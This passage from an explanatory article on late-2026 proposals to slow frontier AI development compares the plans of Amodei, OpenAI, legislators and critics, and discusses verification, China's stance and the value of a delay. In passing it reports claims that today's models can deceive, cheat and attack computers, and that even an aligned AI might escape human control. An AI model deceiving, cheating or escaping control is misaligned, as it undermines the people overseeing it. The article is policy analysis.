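Hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman go beyond Amodei in one respect by arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if people could no longer understand it.

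Their statement does not say who would enforce the limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) cites TechCrunch as noting that the statement does not mention a role for government, although OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments should set the rules. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. A developer that refused to make that promise would face no penalty under the proposal.

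The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", calls for tools that would make a slowdown possible, but not for a promise to use them.

Campaigners for a halt think all of this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to judging models one at a time, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

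Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have backed, an October draft, would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei's last principle explicitly goes beyond imminent danger. If Bullock describes the draft correctly, Anthropic lobbied in October for a weaker law than its chief executive called for in November.

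Other critics think the rules would protect the companies that help to write them. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, told followers that large developers with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out competitors. A critic quoted by Hot Air says that Anthropic's sample legislation applies to models trained with 10^25 FLOP, about 1% of the compute used to train today's frontier models. Developers far behind the leaders would then have to follow rules meant for the leaders.

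The objection to costly paperwork is fair, but a low threshold would cover smaller developers before they could build a dangerous model. A moratorium that exempted them would leave them free to catch up. Anthropic would also have to obey its own rules, so the proposal is not simply a way to restrain rivals.

The proposals would have very different effects on developers that refused to cooperate.

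| Proposal | Microsoft, if it refused | Moonshot, if China stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No duty | No duty |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | No duty, but the government might gain tools to impose one later | No duty |
| Altman and Brockman | No duty unless someone made the standards compulsory | No duty |
| Amodei's legislation | Legal duty, including a possible block on training | No duty to slow down, but continued chip controls |
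| Sanders–Casar bill | Legal duty to stop advanced development | No duty, but pressure through export controls |

### Would China agree?

Nobody knows whether the United States and China would agree to a moratorium, because the United States has not offered China one. The researchers' road map and Chinese officials' hostility to Amodei's plan are evidence against agreement. The official warning about recursive self-improvement, the new dialogue, and China's membership of other treaties with intrusive inspections are evidence for it.

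Trump has given the clearest refusal so far, although people in Washington usually treat China as the likely obstacle to a moratorium. He says he will not slow down, so Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that proposing a halt to him would be a waste of time.

China's reasons to agree also depend on how far behind it is. A government that is losing might welcome a halt, while one about to catch up would probably prefer to wait. Trump claims the US leads by at least a year, while Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. Hot Air quotes a ranking called the Respan Index, on which a Moonshot model released on 4 November came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One index is weak evidence, particularly since public tests tend to overstate the abilities of models that follow the leaders.

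### Could anyone check?

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying a slowdown. But Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both withheld full employee-level access from evaluators to protect their trade secrets. If two willing American companies find it difficult to grant that access, an unwilling one would presumably resist much harder.

Written reports are easier to manipulate. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and also keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that a company could likewise write one document to satisfy a federal law and base its real decisions on another.

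OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses some of the gains from letting models reason step by step. OpenAI's published figures also come from its private code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them.

Checks across borders would be even harder. Hot Air asserts that no Chinese company would admit Western auditors. That may be right, but the auditors could come from an international body, as they do for chemical plants. Inspectors could also monitor large data centres without seeing a company's methods. No government has yet tested either approach on a frontier developer.

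### Would a delay make AI safer?

Amodei's case for delay rests more on reasoning than on research findings. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. He believes another year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk.

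OpenAI fixed security flaws during its 11-day stop in September, which is a little evidence that a developer can make use of even a short pause. But it might have fixed them without stopping, and the repairs provide little evidence about whether a year would be enough to align a much more capable model.

Semafor reports an MIT survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. These estimates are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they are not evidence that delay would reduce it. The problem Westover and Sheffield raise would make any delay harder to end, since regulators who cannot predict how dangerous a model will be cannot easily judge when it is safe to resume. Delay can also harm people by postponing cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

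The benefit also depends on who else stops. By the earlier estimates, a leading Chinese developer working at half its usual pace would need about 12 to 24 months to catch up with American developers that had halted. An American moratorium might therefore gain roughly the year or two that Amodei wants even if China did not join, provided that controls on chips and model access held. After that, the safety of the most capable models would depend on a developer that had never agreed to the moratorium.
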